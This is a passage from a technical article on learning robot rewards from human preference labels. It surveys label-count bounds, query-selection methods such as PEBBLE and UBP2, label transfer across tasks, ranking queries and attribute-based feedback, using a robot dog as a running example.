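where $C$ is a constant and $\Lambda$ measures how poorly the comparisons cover what the best policy does. The number of labels must therefore grow with $\Lambda^2 d/\varepsilon^2$ for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$. Twice as many features need twice as many labels, and half the shortfall needs four times as many. Their pessimistic estimate achieves this rate, so the bound is tight apart from constants. They prove the lower limit for single choices, such as one answer to a prompt, and extend only the upper bound to trajectories.

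Besides known features and answers that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the guarantees assume a limit on the size of the rewards. The upper bound contains $1/\gamma$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}}$$

is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward $R$ that the assumptions allow. Raising $R$ from 1 to 3 multiplies the number of labels in the bound by about 19. Where the curve is nearly flat, people almost always choose the same clip, so their answers hardly show how large the gap is.

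*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents the first algorithm without this exponential growth, which researchers had suspected was unavoidable, for the case where the algorithm chooses what to compare as it learns. The exponential growth therefore came from the earlier methods, while the growth with $d/\varepsilon^2$ comes from noisy answers.

An algorithm can also aim for the right order instead of accurate weights. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) point out that a pair needs no more labels once its reward gap is clearly above or below zero, even if the gap's exact size is still very uncertain. They use labels on pairs whose order is still unclear. In their analysis, the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the closest pairs account for most of the labels. The owner of a robot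 dog wouldn't need many of these labels, since confusing two nearly equal gaits does little harm.

According to *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), the number of labels needed depends on the connectivity of the comparisons as well as on the gap. Suppose the owner compares walks only with walks and trots only with trots. Unless the two gaits share features, no number of labels will show whether a trot is better than a walk. A bound in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) divides the penalty for limited data by a measure of connectivity, so the guaranteed share of correctly ordered pairs falls as the comparisons become less connected.

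### One label for two hundred steps

A label on a two-second clip of aibo covers 200 steps and doesn't show which steps the owner disliked or which feature was responsible. In the worked gradient example, one answer about a quieter clip also lowered the weight on distance. If two clips differ in ten features, the answer gives only the sign of the weighted sum of all ten differences. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) found in simulations that the reward was learned much faster when comparisons were combined with questions about features.

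The credit assignment problem is working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how much more data this problem requires when learning from recorded trajectories of $H$ steps. With one numerical label per trajectory, coming within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The hardest case in their proof has only two actions with predictable results, so the extra factor of $H$ comes entirely from combining $H$ rewards into one number. Their upper bound has the same dependence on $H$ for Bradley-Terry comparisons.

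For 200-step trajectories, that factor is 200. But a person who labelled every step would give 200 answers per trajectory, so the total number of answers would be about the same. In this analysis, coarse labels require more recordings, which a simulator can easily supply, but no extra human effort.

Learning the reward takes far more trajectories if a person's judgment of a trajectory isn't a sum over its stages. Suppose a trajectory counts as a success only if every stage goes right. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed can then double with each added stage. With 20 stages, it can exceed 260,000.

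The best clip length also depends on the kind of label. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides each episode into $m$ equal segments and compares two kinds of feedback on them. If the label is the segment's summed reward plus noise, using more segments hardly speeds up learning. Ren and Xie get a different result, probably because they assume a different kind of noise. Du and colleagues add up small independent errors, which partly cancel, while Ren and Xie allow a single label to be off by much more.

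If the label is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, shorter segments help a great deal. The reward an agent loses while it learns grows with $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $m$ is the number of segments they are split into, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step. Du and colleagues prove that almost all of this growth is unavoidable. For example, a good 200-step walk with an average reward of 0.05 per step has a summed reward of 10. It gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time, and a slightly better walk would almost always get the same label. Each tenth of the walk has a summed reward of 1 and gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time, so the labels can reflect small differences in reward.

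Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend both results to rewards that are linear in $d$ features. They also find that cutting a trajectory at specially chosen points brings no substantial benefit over equal segments. Taken at face value, their lower bound means that the number of thumbs needed for a given performance grows with

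$$d^2 m^2 e^{Hr_{\max}/m}.$$

With $Hr_{\max} = 10$, splitting a 200-step trajectory into five segments of 40 steps requires the fewest labels. Labelling whole trajectories takes about 120 times as many, and labelling each step separately takes about 230 times as many. Christiano and colleagues likewise found clips more useful per label than single frames.

Comparisons have an advantage over thumbs-up labels as the robot improves. Under this model, a thumbs-up amounts to preferring the clip to one with a reward of zero, which soon becomes predictable. A comparison can be between two good walks, which makes the result harder to predict.

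### Comparing from each step onwards

Finer labels can tell the agent more directly which actions worked. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) starts eight trajectories from the same state and compares every pair at each time step, based on what happened from that step onwards. An action's credit is the number of comparisons its trajectory won minus the number it lost, divided by the number of opponents. If the trajectory did better than five of the other seven and worse than two, the action gets $(5 - 2)/7 \approx 0.43$. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-credit actions more likely, without a reward model.

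The table compares this with giving every action in a trajectory the same credit, for both comparisons and numerical rewards. The scores are averages of five runs.

| Task | Comparisons, whole trajectory | Comparisons, each step | Numbers, whole trajectory | Numbers, each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 499 | 500 | 499 |
| Acrobot | −87 | −86 | −90 | −86 |
| Lunar Lander | 151 | 262 | 228 | 242 |
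| Hopper | 1,627 | 1,594 | 1,393 | 1,287 |
| Half-Cheetah | −39 | 1,094 | 2 | 1,123 |

On Half-Cheetah, the agent learned almost nothing from whole-trajectory labels, whether comparisons or numbers, and did much better with labels at each step. The obstacle was therefore credit assignment, not the use of comparisons instead of numbers. The Lunar Lander results suggest the same, but the agent's scores with whole-trajectory labels varied widely between runs. On the other three tasks, finer labels made little difference.

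Every pair of trajectories needs a label at every step. Eight trajectories form 28 pairs, so a group of eight 1,000-step Half-Cheetah trajectories takes 28,000 labels, and a run of three million steps takes 10.5 million. Yu found that comparing all pairs only at every tenth step kept 99% of the score with a tenth of the labels. Comparing one random pair at every step used slightly more labels and kept only 81%, because a single win or loss is a noisy measure of an action, while the outlook changes little within ten steps. The labels in these tests came from the simulator's own reward. Even a tenth of them, about a million, would take a person more than a thousand hours at four seconds each, and the person would have to watch much more than a two-second clip to judge everything that followed a given step.

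Wrong labels did much more harm when they were spread at random than when they were mainly on near-ties, pairs with almost equal outcomes. When Yu flipped 25% of the labels at random, the Lunar Lander score fell from 262 to 70, but with about as many errors mainly on near-ties, the score was 258. Random flips at that rate cancel half the signal even for pairs that differ clearly, whereas mistakes on near-ties mostly add noise.

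A reward model can do some of the credit assignment by combining many labels. Yu trained one on the same step-by-step comparisons, and it scored 2,371 on Half-Cheetah, against 1,481 for the direct method over the same three million steps. On Lunar Lander, it scored lower than the direct method, 205 against 262. The summed rewards there explained only about 70% of the comparisons, so there was no accurate per-step reward for the model to learn.

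### Labels on behaviour the robot has outgrown

Labels collected early in training become less useful as the robot improves, so new ones are needed. The owner of an untrained robot dog can only compare one way of flailing on the floor with another, which gives the reward model little information about which of two competent walks is more natural. By the end of training on an Atari game in 2017, the reward model was no longer being trained on the oldest 45% of its labels.

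The number of labelled trajectories in Ren and Xie's bound grows in proportion to a ratio, $C$. For each action in each state, the ratio compares how often the best policy takes that action with how often it occurs in the labelled data, and $C$ is the largest of these values. If a good walk depends on a kind of stride that is a hundred times rarer in the data than in the walk, the bound rises a hundredfold. If the stride never occurs in the data, $C$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. This helps to explain why the agents whose labels all came from the start of training did so badly.

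The same ratio appears in Ren and Xie's bounds for numerical scores, so a more informative label wouldn't remove the problem. It helps to show people better behaviour, either by spreading the queries over training or by starting with recordings that already include competent walking. But spreading the queries requires the owner to remain available while the robot learns.

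## How far can the number fall if people still say only which is better?

Teaching a simulated robot a backflip took 900 labels in 2017 and 50 in 2021. The largest savings have come from preparing the robot better before anyone answers a query, rather than from choosing better pairs of clips.

### Choosing the pairs

A perfect rule would pick the query whose answer improves the robot most. The size of that improvement is the expected value of information. Let $V(\pi)$ be the summed reward that a policy $\pi$ should earn, given everything known so far, and $V(\pi \mid y)$ the same estimate after the answer $y$. The value of a query is then

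$$\sum_y P(y)\,\max_\pi V(\pi \mid y) - \max_\pi V(\pi).$$

Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible for the robot dog. One gives a soft walk 10 and a brisk walk 6, and the other reverses these values. Without a query, either walk earns 8 on average. If the owner says which walk is better, the robot can use that one and earn 10, so the query is worth 2. A query about whether it is worse to fall forwards or backwards is worth nothing, even if the two functions disagree more strongly about that, because a robot that walks does neither.

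Lee and colleagues explain that this quantity is intractable for real tasks because it involves every trajectory the retrained policy might produce. An algorithm would have to retrain the robot for each possible answer to each candidate query. Researchers therefore use rules that need less computation, such as the 2017 rule of choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree. Entropy sampling instead picks the pairs whose predicted preference probability is closest to 50%.

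Entropy sampling and disagreement sampling can rank pairs differently. Suppose three reward models give clip A a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of beating clip B, while all three give clip C a 50% chance of beating clip D. Entropy sampling treats the two pairs alike because the average prediction is 50% for both. Disagreement sampling picks A and B because the models' predictions differ only for that pair. C and D may be equally good, in which case a person's choice between them would be random.

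Neither rule reliably beats choosing pairs at random. Lee and colleagues found that both helped a four-legged robot learn to walk, but made no difference for a two-legged walker or a running cheetah. The rules hardly mattered on easy robot-arm tasks, such as closing a drawer, and generally helped on harder ones. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 0.1% for entropy sampling on a door-opening task, where the paper's own selection rule reached about 71%.

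*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on robot-arm tasks with only ten queries each. In the scores below, 100 is roughly expert level.

| Task | Random pairs | Disagreement about reward | Disagreement about value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a bin | 71.9 | 78.5 | 93.3 |
| Pressing a button behind a wall | 77.2 | 67.4 | 77.7 |
| Closing a door | 72.3 | 88.3 | 94.8 |
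| Closing a tap | 59.4 | 48.7 | 73.1 |
| Inserting a peg | 13.8 | 9.7 | 79.0 |
| Reaching a point | 83.3 | 86.6 | 88.0 |
| Sweeping | 28.7 | 18.2 | 78.5 |

Disagreement about reward did worse than random choice on four of the seven tasks. Yang and colleagues explain this with an example much like the two falls: the reward models may disagree most about actions that no good policy would take. Their own rule, in the last column, uses value functions, which estimate the total reward from a state onwards if the agent acts well from there. They train two value functions, $V_1$ and $V_2$, from two different reward models, and pick the trajectories $A$ and $B$ that maximise

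$$\big|\,[V_1(A) - V_1(B)] - [V_2(A) - V_2(B)]\,\big|.$$

Each bracket is the amount by which one value function rates $A$ above $B$, so the rule selects pairs for which this amount differs most between the two functions, in size or sign. A value function depends on what the agent would do next, so uncertainty about a reward that the agent would avoid counts for less. The rule still only approximates the expected value of information, but it is closer to the right criterion.

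Zhao and Jun instead want to put every pair in the right order, including pairs of bad answers, and their rule favours pairs whose order is still uncertain. This aim suits a reward model that has to rank chatbot answers of any quality, but training a robot dog doesn't require knowing which of two falls is worse.

### PEBBLE: exploring before the first query

No selection rule helps much when every available clip shows the robot flailing on the floor. In *PEBBLE*, the robot therefore explores on its own before anyone gives a label. In this stage it earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

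$$r_{\text{explore}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert,$$

where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s$ among all those in memory. A state far from its neighbours earns a high reward, so the robot keeps moving into postures that it has not tried. After 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes, the exploration reward disappears and the queries begin. The first clips then show a range of coherent movements, which are easier to compare and reveal more about what the person wants.

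The queries come in sessions, one every 20,000 steps. For the two-legged walker and the cheetah, a budget of 1,400 labels meant ten sessions of 140. After each session, the algorithm refits the reward model and relabels every stored step with its new reward. This relabeling lets it use soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains on the same stored steps many times.

Lee and colleagues tested these parts on the four-legged robot by adding them one at a time, with 1,400 labels. Relabelling improved performance significantly. Adding exploration then improved both learning speed and the final result.

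The main experiments used a scripted teacher and ten runs per setting. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four and running as a cheetah. With 1,400 labels, *PEBBLE* did as well as soft actor-critic trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also tried 700 and 400 labels, but claim this only for 1,400. They rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm and gave it up to 2,100 labels, but it still did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. Adding the exploration stage improved its results on both walking tasks.

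So the number of labels for a standard movement task did not fall below the 700 used in 2017. But these counts come from different tasks, and when the methods were compared on the same tasks, *PEBBLE* performed better with fewer labels.

Tasks for a robot arm needed many more labels. Lee and colleagues set budgets of 2,500 to 10,000 labels for four of them, including opening a door and pressing a button, and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and for sweeping an object into a hole. A person who took four seconds per answer would need 56 hours to label 50,000 comparisons. A script can label them in moments, which is one reason budgets in this field can grow without objection.

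### Two backflips, four years apart

Lee and colleagues also taught four behaviours themselves, by comparing one-second clips for at most an hour each:

| Behaviour | Queries |
|---|---|
| Cart swinging a pole | 50 |
| Hopper doing a backflip | 50 |
| Four-legged robot waving a front leg | 200 |
| Two-legged robot walking on both legs | 200 |

The last resembles the case of the robot dog. The benchmark already had a hand-written reward for walking, and an agent trained on it earned the maximum score while using only one leg. After 200 comparisons, the robot walked on both legs in a more human-like way.

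The backflip invites a direct comparison with the one from 2017. Part of the difference probably does come from the algorithm. In 2017 there was no exploration stage, and the learning algorithm discarded each batch of experience after using it. But several other things differed as well:

- Nobody looked for the minimum in 2017, and fewer than 900 labels might have been enough.
- The standard of success may have differed. The 2017 robot flipped, landed upright and repeated the trick. Lee and colleagues show a backflip but give no measure of how reliably the robot performed it.
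- The simulations were not identical. The 2017 hopper came from OpenAI's Gym, while Lee and colleagues took their movement tasks from DeepMind's Control Suite.
- The clips were shorter in 2021.

In both cases, the people who built the system gave the labels and judged the outcome by eye. The two results therefore show that 50 labels can be enough for a backflip, but not that *PEBBLE* is eighteen times as efficient. The comparison with the rebuilt 2017 method is better evidence, but it supports a more modest claim, that the older method did not reach its own ceiling even with one and a half times as many labels.

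A backflip took 50 labels and a scripted walk took 1,400 partly because the targets were different. The scripted experiments measure how close an agent gets to the highest possible score on a formula, while a person teaching a backflip stops when the motion looks like a backflip.

### Labels that the reward model gives itself

*SURF* (2022) built on *PEBBLE* and tried to learn more from each answer. An agent in training produces far more clips than anyone will compare. When the reward model predicted with enough confidence which of two unlabelled clips a person would prefer, *SURF* used that prediction as a training label, called a pseudo-label. It also made several training examples from each real answer by cropping the two clips at slightly different points, assuming the preference would stay the same.

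Both tricks add an assumption about how preferences behave, such as that a clip doesn't become worse when it starts a few frames later, but no new information about the person. If the assumption is right, the reward model needs fewer labels because it doesn't have to learn the same thing from them. Pseudo-labels can also reinforce a mistake when the reward model is confidently wrong.

### Planning towards informative behaviour

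The exploration in *PEBBLE* stops when the queries start. Nabail and colleagues keep it going for as long as there are labels to collect, and direct it at whatever the robot is still unsure about. Their robot learns a model of its environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. With this model, it can try out a sequence of actions in imagination before it moves. Each imagined trajectory of $H$ steps gets the score

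$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\bar r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big) + \gamma^H\big(\bar q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big).$$

Here $\bar r_t$ is the average reward that several reward models predict for step $t$, and $\bar q_H$ is the estimated value of everything after the last step. The three $\sigma$ terms measure how uncertain the robot is about the reward, the effect of its actions and the long-term value. The algorithm adds this uncertainty as a bonus, using weights $\lambda$ that it adjusts as it runs. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again. It therefore favours behaviour that is either good or informative, and the people who answer queries see both kinds.

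Queries are chosen on the same principle. Several reward models predict the chance that the first clip in each candidate pair wins, and the pair's score is the mean of these predictions plus their standard deviation. The score is 1 if every model is certain that the first clip wins, and also if half are certain of each outcome. The highest scores, about 1.2, go to pairs where a large majority is certain that the first clip wins and the rest are certain that the second does. The rule therefore favours clips that are probably good but still uncertain.

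Nabail and colleagues tested this on ten robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher. The budget ranged from 500 labels for closing a door to 10,000 for using a hammer. They averaged success throughout training, so a method that learns earlier scores higher.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| *UBP2* | 76.1% |
| The same without uncertainty bonuses or optimistic queries | 62.6% |
| *MRN*, an earlier method without a model of the environment | 61.6% |
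| *RUNE*, another such method | 60.8% |

With the planning bonuses but without the query rule, the average was 69.3%, so the query rule accounts for about half of the gain over the stripped-down version. Results differed widely between tasks. With 10,000 labels, success at hammering averaged only 30%.

All four methods had the same number of labels, so these results show faster learning within a given budget, not that a smaller budget is enough. Nabail and colleagues did cut the budget on two tasks and report that the method remained effective. For opening a drawer and sweeping into a hole, 5,000 labels is far below the 25,000 or 50,000 that Lee and colleagues allowed. But Nabail and colleagues took their budgets from earlier research, so that reduction can't be credited to *UBP2*, and its success rate at sweeping averaged only 36%.

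The method requires more computation and a reliable model of the environment. At each step, the planner evaluates 512 sequences of actions and refines them six times. When the robot had to learn from camera images instead of exact positions, the method did worse on the cheetah running task than methods that don't learn a model of the environment.

### Starting from recordings

A robot doesn't need to discover useful behaviour if it already has recordings of it. Yang and colleagues gave their method 1,000 recorded trajectories for each robot-arm task, without rewards. The method chose ten pairs from these recordings, fitted a reward model to the preference labels, and used the model to assign a reward to every recorded step. A standard offline algorithm, which learns from stored data without trial and error, then trained the policy.

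With only ten labels, the reward model is very uncertain, and the policy could easily end up exploiting the model's errors. Yang and colleagues guard against this by lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 for the 30% of steps on which the value estimates vary most. A reward ten steps ahead then counts for 3% of its full value instead of 90%, so an overestimated reward has less influence on earlier decisions.

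On ten robot-arm tasks, the method averaged more than 65 points with ten queries. The best rival, which also chooses queries for their effect on the final policy, averaged 57, and a method based on reward disagreement about 30. The labels came from a script. Performance also kept improving well beyond ten queries on some tasks:

| Queries | Hammering | Pushing | Pushing a coffee cup | Taking parts apart |
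|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.3 | 50.9 | 56.7 | 26.6 |
| 20 | 75.9 | 76.8 | 55.3 | 30.6 |
| 30 | 79.1 | 82.7 | 58.9 | 35.7 |
| 100 | 79.9 | 84.0 | 59.5 | 38.3 |

Most of the benefit had arrived by 30 queries, which would take a person about two minutes.

The ten-label results are impressive on some tasks but nearly meaningless on others, where the agent scored almost as well without a useful reward. Of the 1,000 recorded trajectories, 50 came from a scripted policy that could do the task, with some noise added, and 950 came from the same policy with random actions 80% of the time. Offline algorithms tend to stay close to the behaviour they have seen, and earlier research had found that they can do well even with the wrong reward. Yang and colleagues checked this by training on a reward of zero everywhere. On the pushing task, the agent scored 57.5 without any information about the goal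 and 59.1 with ten labels. On a soccer task, it scored 44.0 with the true reward reversed and 45.4 with ten labels. On other tasks the labels helped much more, raising the score from 29.0 to 78.5 for sweeping and from 7.6 to 59.4 for pushing a coffee cup.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method with 15 people on five Atari games, where it outperformed the competing methods in every game. Each person made 50 comparisons per game, which adds up to 750, so the human test used far more than ten labels.

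This approach suits a company that already has thousands of hours of data from its robots. It would not help with a gait that is not in the recordings. The owner would also have to wait between questions, because the method retrains its reward and value functions after every answer.

### Borrowing labels from other tasks

People who compare robots on different tasks often care about similar things, such as direct movement or a firm grip. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) uses this overlap to pretrain a reward model on about ten related tasks. It uses meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a few gradient steps can adapt to any of these tasks. The pretrained model then needs fewer labels on a new task than one that starts from random weights.

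The earlier tasks still need many labels. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, put the number at ten thousand or more, plus hundreds to thousands on the new task. When they tested the method with 100 labels on each of two or three earlier tasks and 100 on the new one, it performed poorly.

Their own method uses no labels at all on the new task. It does need people to have compared 100 pairs of clips on each of two or three related tasks. The annotators were graduate students and staff who had some experience with robot arms. The method works as follows:

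1. A neural network turns each clip into a short list of numbers. Subtracting the list for one clip from the list for the other describes how the two differ.
2. A second network compresses these differences. Its training pushes comparisons from different tasks into the same region, while keeping "first is better" apart from "second is better".
3. On the new task, the robot produces clips of its own. The method matches pairs of these clips to labelled pairs from the earlier tasks, using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the best overall correspondence between two sets.
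4. Each new pair takes the majority label of its matches, with closer matches counting for more.
5. The reward model, which has already trained on the earlier tasks, continues training on these borrowed labels. A label counts for less when the matches disagree or the new pair looks unlike anything in the earlier data.

The rest of the method is *PEBBLE*, with borrowed labels in place of human ones. In one example, the method matched two attempts at sweeping an object to two attempts at closing a window, where both pairs differed in how efficiently the arm approached. It matched another sweeping pair, in which the arm made proper contact with the object in only one attempt, to a pair from door opening.

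Wang and colleagues report that the method matched or beat preference learning with labels from the true reward on the new task. When the earlier labels came from a different robot, performance fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. They also transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm, which stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved an object into a container in 6 of 10. With an older label-borrowing method, the arm succeeded in 2 and 1 attempts, respectively.

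Wang and colleagues measured success by whether the robot completed the task, and checked the borrowed labels against the simulator's reward. They did not ask people whether they liked the resulting movements. In the compressed differences, the direction that separated better clips from worse ones was most closely related to progress towards the object, then to the directness of the path, and only weakly to smoothness. This suggests that the preferences that carry over are for qualities nearly everyone wants from a robot arm. Labels from other tasks are unlikely to contain an owner's preference for a slightly bouncy walk, and Wang and colleagues say that transfer to entirely new qualities remains an open problem.

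### More than two clips at a time

People can also compare several clips in one query. If they rank them, a natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model treats the ranking as a series of choices: first the best of all the clips, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three clips,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)} + e^{R(C)}} \cdot \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(B)} + e^{R(C)}}.$$

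This is the Plackett-Luce model. The second factor is the usual formula for a pair. Four clips have 24 possible orders, so a ranking can carry up to 4.6 bits.

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the savings on the simpler problem of learning which words have a positive meaning. They simulated the answers from real people's ratings of the words, and timed other people answering each kind of question. An algorithm chose the words in every case. The last column multiplies the number of answers by the time each one takes.

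| Question | Answers for 75% accuracy | Time per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this word positive or negative? | 1,310 | 4.4 s | 95 min |
| Which of these four is the most positive (or negative), and which label does it get? | 468 | 6.5 s | 51 min |
| Rank these four and mark the last positive one | 191 | 17.3 s | 55 min |

Ranking cut the number of answers by 85% but the time by only about 42%. Picking one word out of four saved slightly more time, although it took more than twice as many answers. Label counts can therefore mislead when the questions differ. When Martín-Urcelay and colleagues let the algorithm choose questions by expected information per second, the total time fell by more than 57% compared with single labels.

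The savings for robot clips are harder to predict. The baseline here was a label for a single word, whereas comparing two clips already involves some ranking. People can also take in four words at a glance, but four 1.5-second clips take six seconds to watch in sequence, and the viewer has to remember the first while watching the last. Still, ranking does seem to help with trajectories. Yang and colleagues tested a rival method, *LiRE*, which builds a ranked list of trajectories. With ten queries, it averaged about 61 points on the ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 31 for a method that learns from separate pairs. The two methods differ in other ways too, so ranking may not explain the whole gap.

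### Does "hundreds" still hold?

For a robot that starts without recordings or earlier labels, budgets with a scripted teacher are still 400 to 1,400 queries for walking and running, and 500 to 10,000 for robot arms in the latest work. The clearest exceptions are the behaviours that Lee and colleagues taught by answering 50 queries themselves, but those were simple to recognise and had no target score.

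A robot that starts with suitable data can need far fewer new labels. Ten to thirty can be enough if the recordings already include competent behaviour, and it may need none if people have labelled related tasks. But people still have to provide those earlier labels. *PrefO2O* needs 200 or 300 human labels in its usual setting, about as many as Lee and colleagues used to teach a natural walk directly. The same labels can serve many new tasks, so a manufacturer could pay for them once, as chatbot developers do, and leave only the last few choices to the owner.

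None of these experiments has shown that a few labels can capture an ordinary owner's taste. Scripts with a known goal supplied the labels for the ten-label results, and researchers supplied them for the human-taught behaviours. Ten answers of at most one bit each can distinguish at most 1,024 gaits. If an owner gives only ten answers, the manufacturer's choice of which gaits to offer would matter at least as much as the answers.

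## Can the objective be stated in named concepts after all?

An owner who finds a robot dog too loud at night can ask it to move more softly and take smaller steps. Ordinary preference-based reinforcement learning cannot use that request because it accepts only a choice between two clips. Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati argue in *Relative Behavioral Attributes* that this restriction leaves much of what people know about their own goals unused.

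### Most goals are partly nameable

Guan and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid whose standard reward combines measurable quantities such as speed and control force. An agent trained on this reward runs at the right speed but looks unnatural. Because the missing part is hard to put into words, researchers usually turn to comparisons and learn the entire goal from them, including the parts that users could have named.

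Guan and colleagues think most goals have both tacit and nameable parts. People who can't define a style of walking may still know how they want it to change. A request for smaller steps rules out many more reward functions than a choice between two clips, because the choice doesn't show what the person was reacting to. The system can also reuse the concept of a small step with the next user.

The assumption that goals are tacit is most plausible where the available words don't describe what matters. An engineer asked for a more natural walk can't tell from the request what to change. Whether a walk looks natural probably depends on timing, balance and shifts of weight together, and most viewers couldn't list these factors or say how they trade off. Good prose is also hard to specify. A reader can ask for shorter sentences and more examples and get a text that has both but is still dull.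 Guan and colleagues themselves say that it can be extremely hard to build a reward for dialogue or summaries purely from explicit concepts. With comparisons, people don't have to identify the cause of a preference, and no list of attributes distracts them from what is wrong.

When words cover only part of a goal, Guan and colleagues take the rest from recordings that already show competent movement.

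### Learning what "softer" means

Their method starts before any user arrives. The robot's maker chooses some named attributes, such as softness and step size, and puts recorded clips in order for each one. A neural network $f$ then learns to score every state for every attribute. The strength of attribute $\alpha$ in a trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of these scores,

$$\zeta(\tau, \alpha) = \sum_{s \in \tau} f(s, \alpha),$$

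and the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two strengths into a probability:

$$P(\tau_1 \text{ shows more } \alpha \text{ than } \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\zeta(\tau_1, \alpha) - \zeta(\tau_2, \alpha))}}.$$

This method uses the usual Bradley-Terry formula, but the labels record which walk is softer rather than which is better. The loss is still cross-entropy. One network handles all the attributes, and its input includes either the attribute's number on the list or a numerical encoding of its text description.

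Each clip now has a list of scores, $v(\tau)$, with one score per attribute. But the robot still needs a reward for every step that leads it towards a chosen combination of scores. Guan and colleagues therefore train a second network, $r(s \mid g)$, whose reward depends on a target $g$. They draw three recordings at random and use the scores of one as the target. A program then labels the other two, preferring $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ if

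$$\lVert v(\tau_1) - g \rVert < \lVert v(\tau_2) - g \rVert - \xi,$$

where the small margin $\xi$ excludes near-ties. For example, if the target is a softness of 2 and a step size of −1, a clip with scores $(1.5, -1)$ is 0.5 away and a clip with $(2, 1)$ is 2 away, so the program prefers the clip with $(1.5, -1)$. Even 200 clips provide nearly four million such triples, and none of these labels requires a person. The reward function learns from them through the Bradley-Terry model, as it would from human preferences.

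The user then searches for the right target by saying "more" or "less". Suppose the step sizes in the recordings have scores from −8 to 8. The robot first walks with a target of 0, and the user asks for smaller steps. The next target is −4, halfway between −8 and 0. If those steps are too small, the robot tries −2. Each answer halves the remaining range, so three answers reduce it to an eighth of the original. The user can adjust several attributes in the same round.

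In principle, the reward function has learned from the recordings how to combine small steps with a plausible gait, so the owner sets only the named parts of the objective, such as small steps, and doesn't have to define a natural walk.

### Editing one clip at a time

This global method needs a fixed list of attributes, because the target has one entry for each. Guan and colleagues also propose a local method, which needs no target scores. The robot shows a clip $c$, and the user names one attribute and a direction $h$, such as "softer". The reward function should favour a trajectory that is noticeably softer but otherwise as similar to $c$ as possible.

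To train it, the robot's maker supplies pairs of clips in which one is a slightly edited version of the other. If $\tau_e$ is the edited version and $\tau_n$ is some other recording, the model is

$$P(\tau_e \succ \tau_n \mid \alpha, h, c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_e) - R(\tau_n))}},$$

where $R$ is the summed reward given the attribute, the direction and the original clip. The other recordings are random, so most of them change too much, too little or the wrong thing.

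The local method can add attributes without enlarging a target vector, but it needs more rounds because each round makes only a small change. Its training pairs are also harder to collect, since someone has to find clips that differ slightly in one attribute and hardly at all in the others. People may disagree about what counts as a slight difference.

### The test against comparisons

Guan and colleagues tested both methods in four simulated settings with nine attributes in total. In each setting, they drew 20 target behaviours that were not in the recordings. A simulated user gave up to 500 answers, stopping once the robot's behaviour was within a set tolerance of the target. The tolerance divided each attribute into roughly five to ten levels.

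The table gives the average number of answers in successful trials, with the success rate in brackets.

| Setting | Attributes | Global method | Local method | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | Step size, softness | 3.8 (100%) | 5.5 (95%) | 85 (100%) |
| Arm lifting an object | Speed, instability | 2.8 (100%) | 12.2 (70%) | 160 (60%) |
| Car changing lanes | Sharpness of steering, distance to the car behind | 4.0 (95%) | 7.1 (70%) | 162 (100%) |
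| Snake | Width of bend, compression, speed | 4.2 (85%) | 6.5 (55%) | Average not reported (5%) |

When the global method received attributes described in words, it took 2.5 to 6.4 rounds and succeeded in at least 80% of trials in every setting.

Guan and colleagues helped the comparison learner by giving it the policies that had produced the recordings, so it only had to pick the best of many ready-made trajectories, without any reinforcement learning. They also tried several ways of choosing queries and reported the best result. The learner's averages look better than its overall performance because they leave out failures. If each failed trial with the arm counted as 500 labels, the average there would rise from 160 to about 296. The number of labels also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 184 for lane changes, which is more than the average.

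The attribute methods failed mostly near the extremes, such as very soft or very reckless movement. In one trial with the walker, raising the target step size from 18.51 to 18.62 did not lengthen the steps, and the search got stuck. The attribute scores remained accurate at the extremes, so the failures came from the reward function that had to reproduce them. The local method sometimes returned the same behaviour the user had asked it to change.

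### Where the 85 labels went

The walker's target is one of 25 combinations if its two attributes have five levels each, or one of 100 if they have ten. Identifying it therefore takes between $\log_2 25 \approx 4.6$ and $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. Since a preference label carries at most one bit, a learner that already knew the two attributes would need only five to seven well-chosen, error-free answers. The global method came close to this minimum. If the user says "more" or "less" about both attributes each time, 3.8 rounds carry about 7.5 bits.

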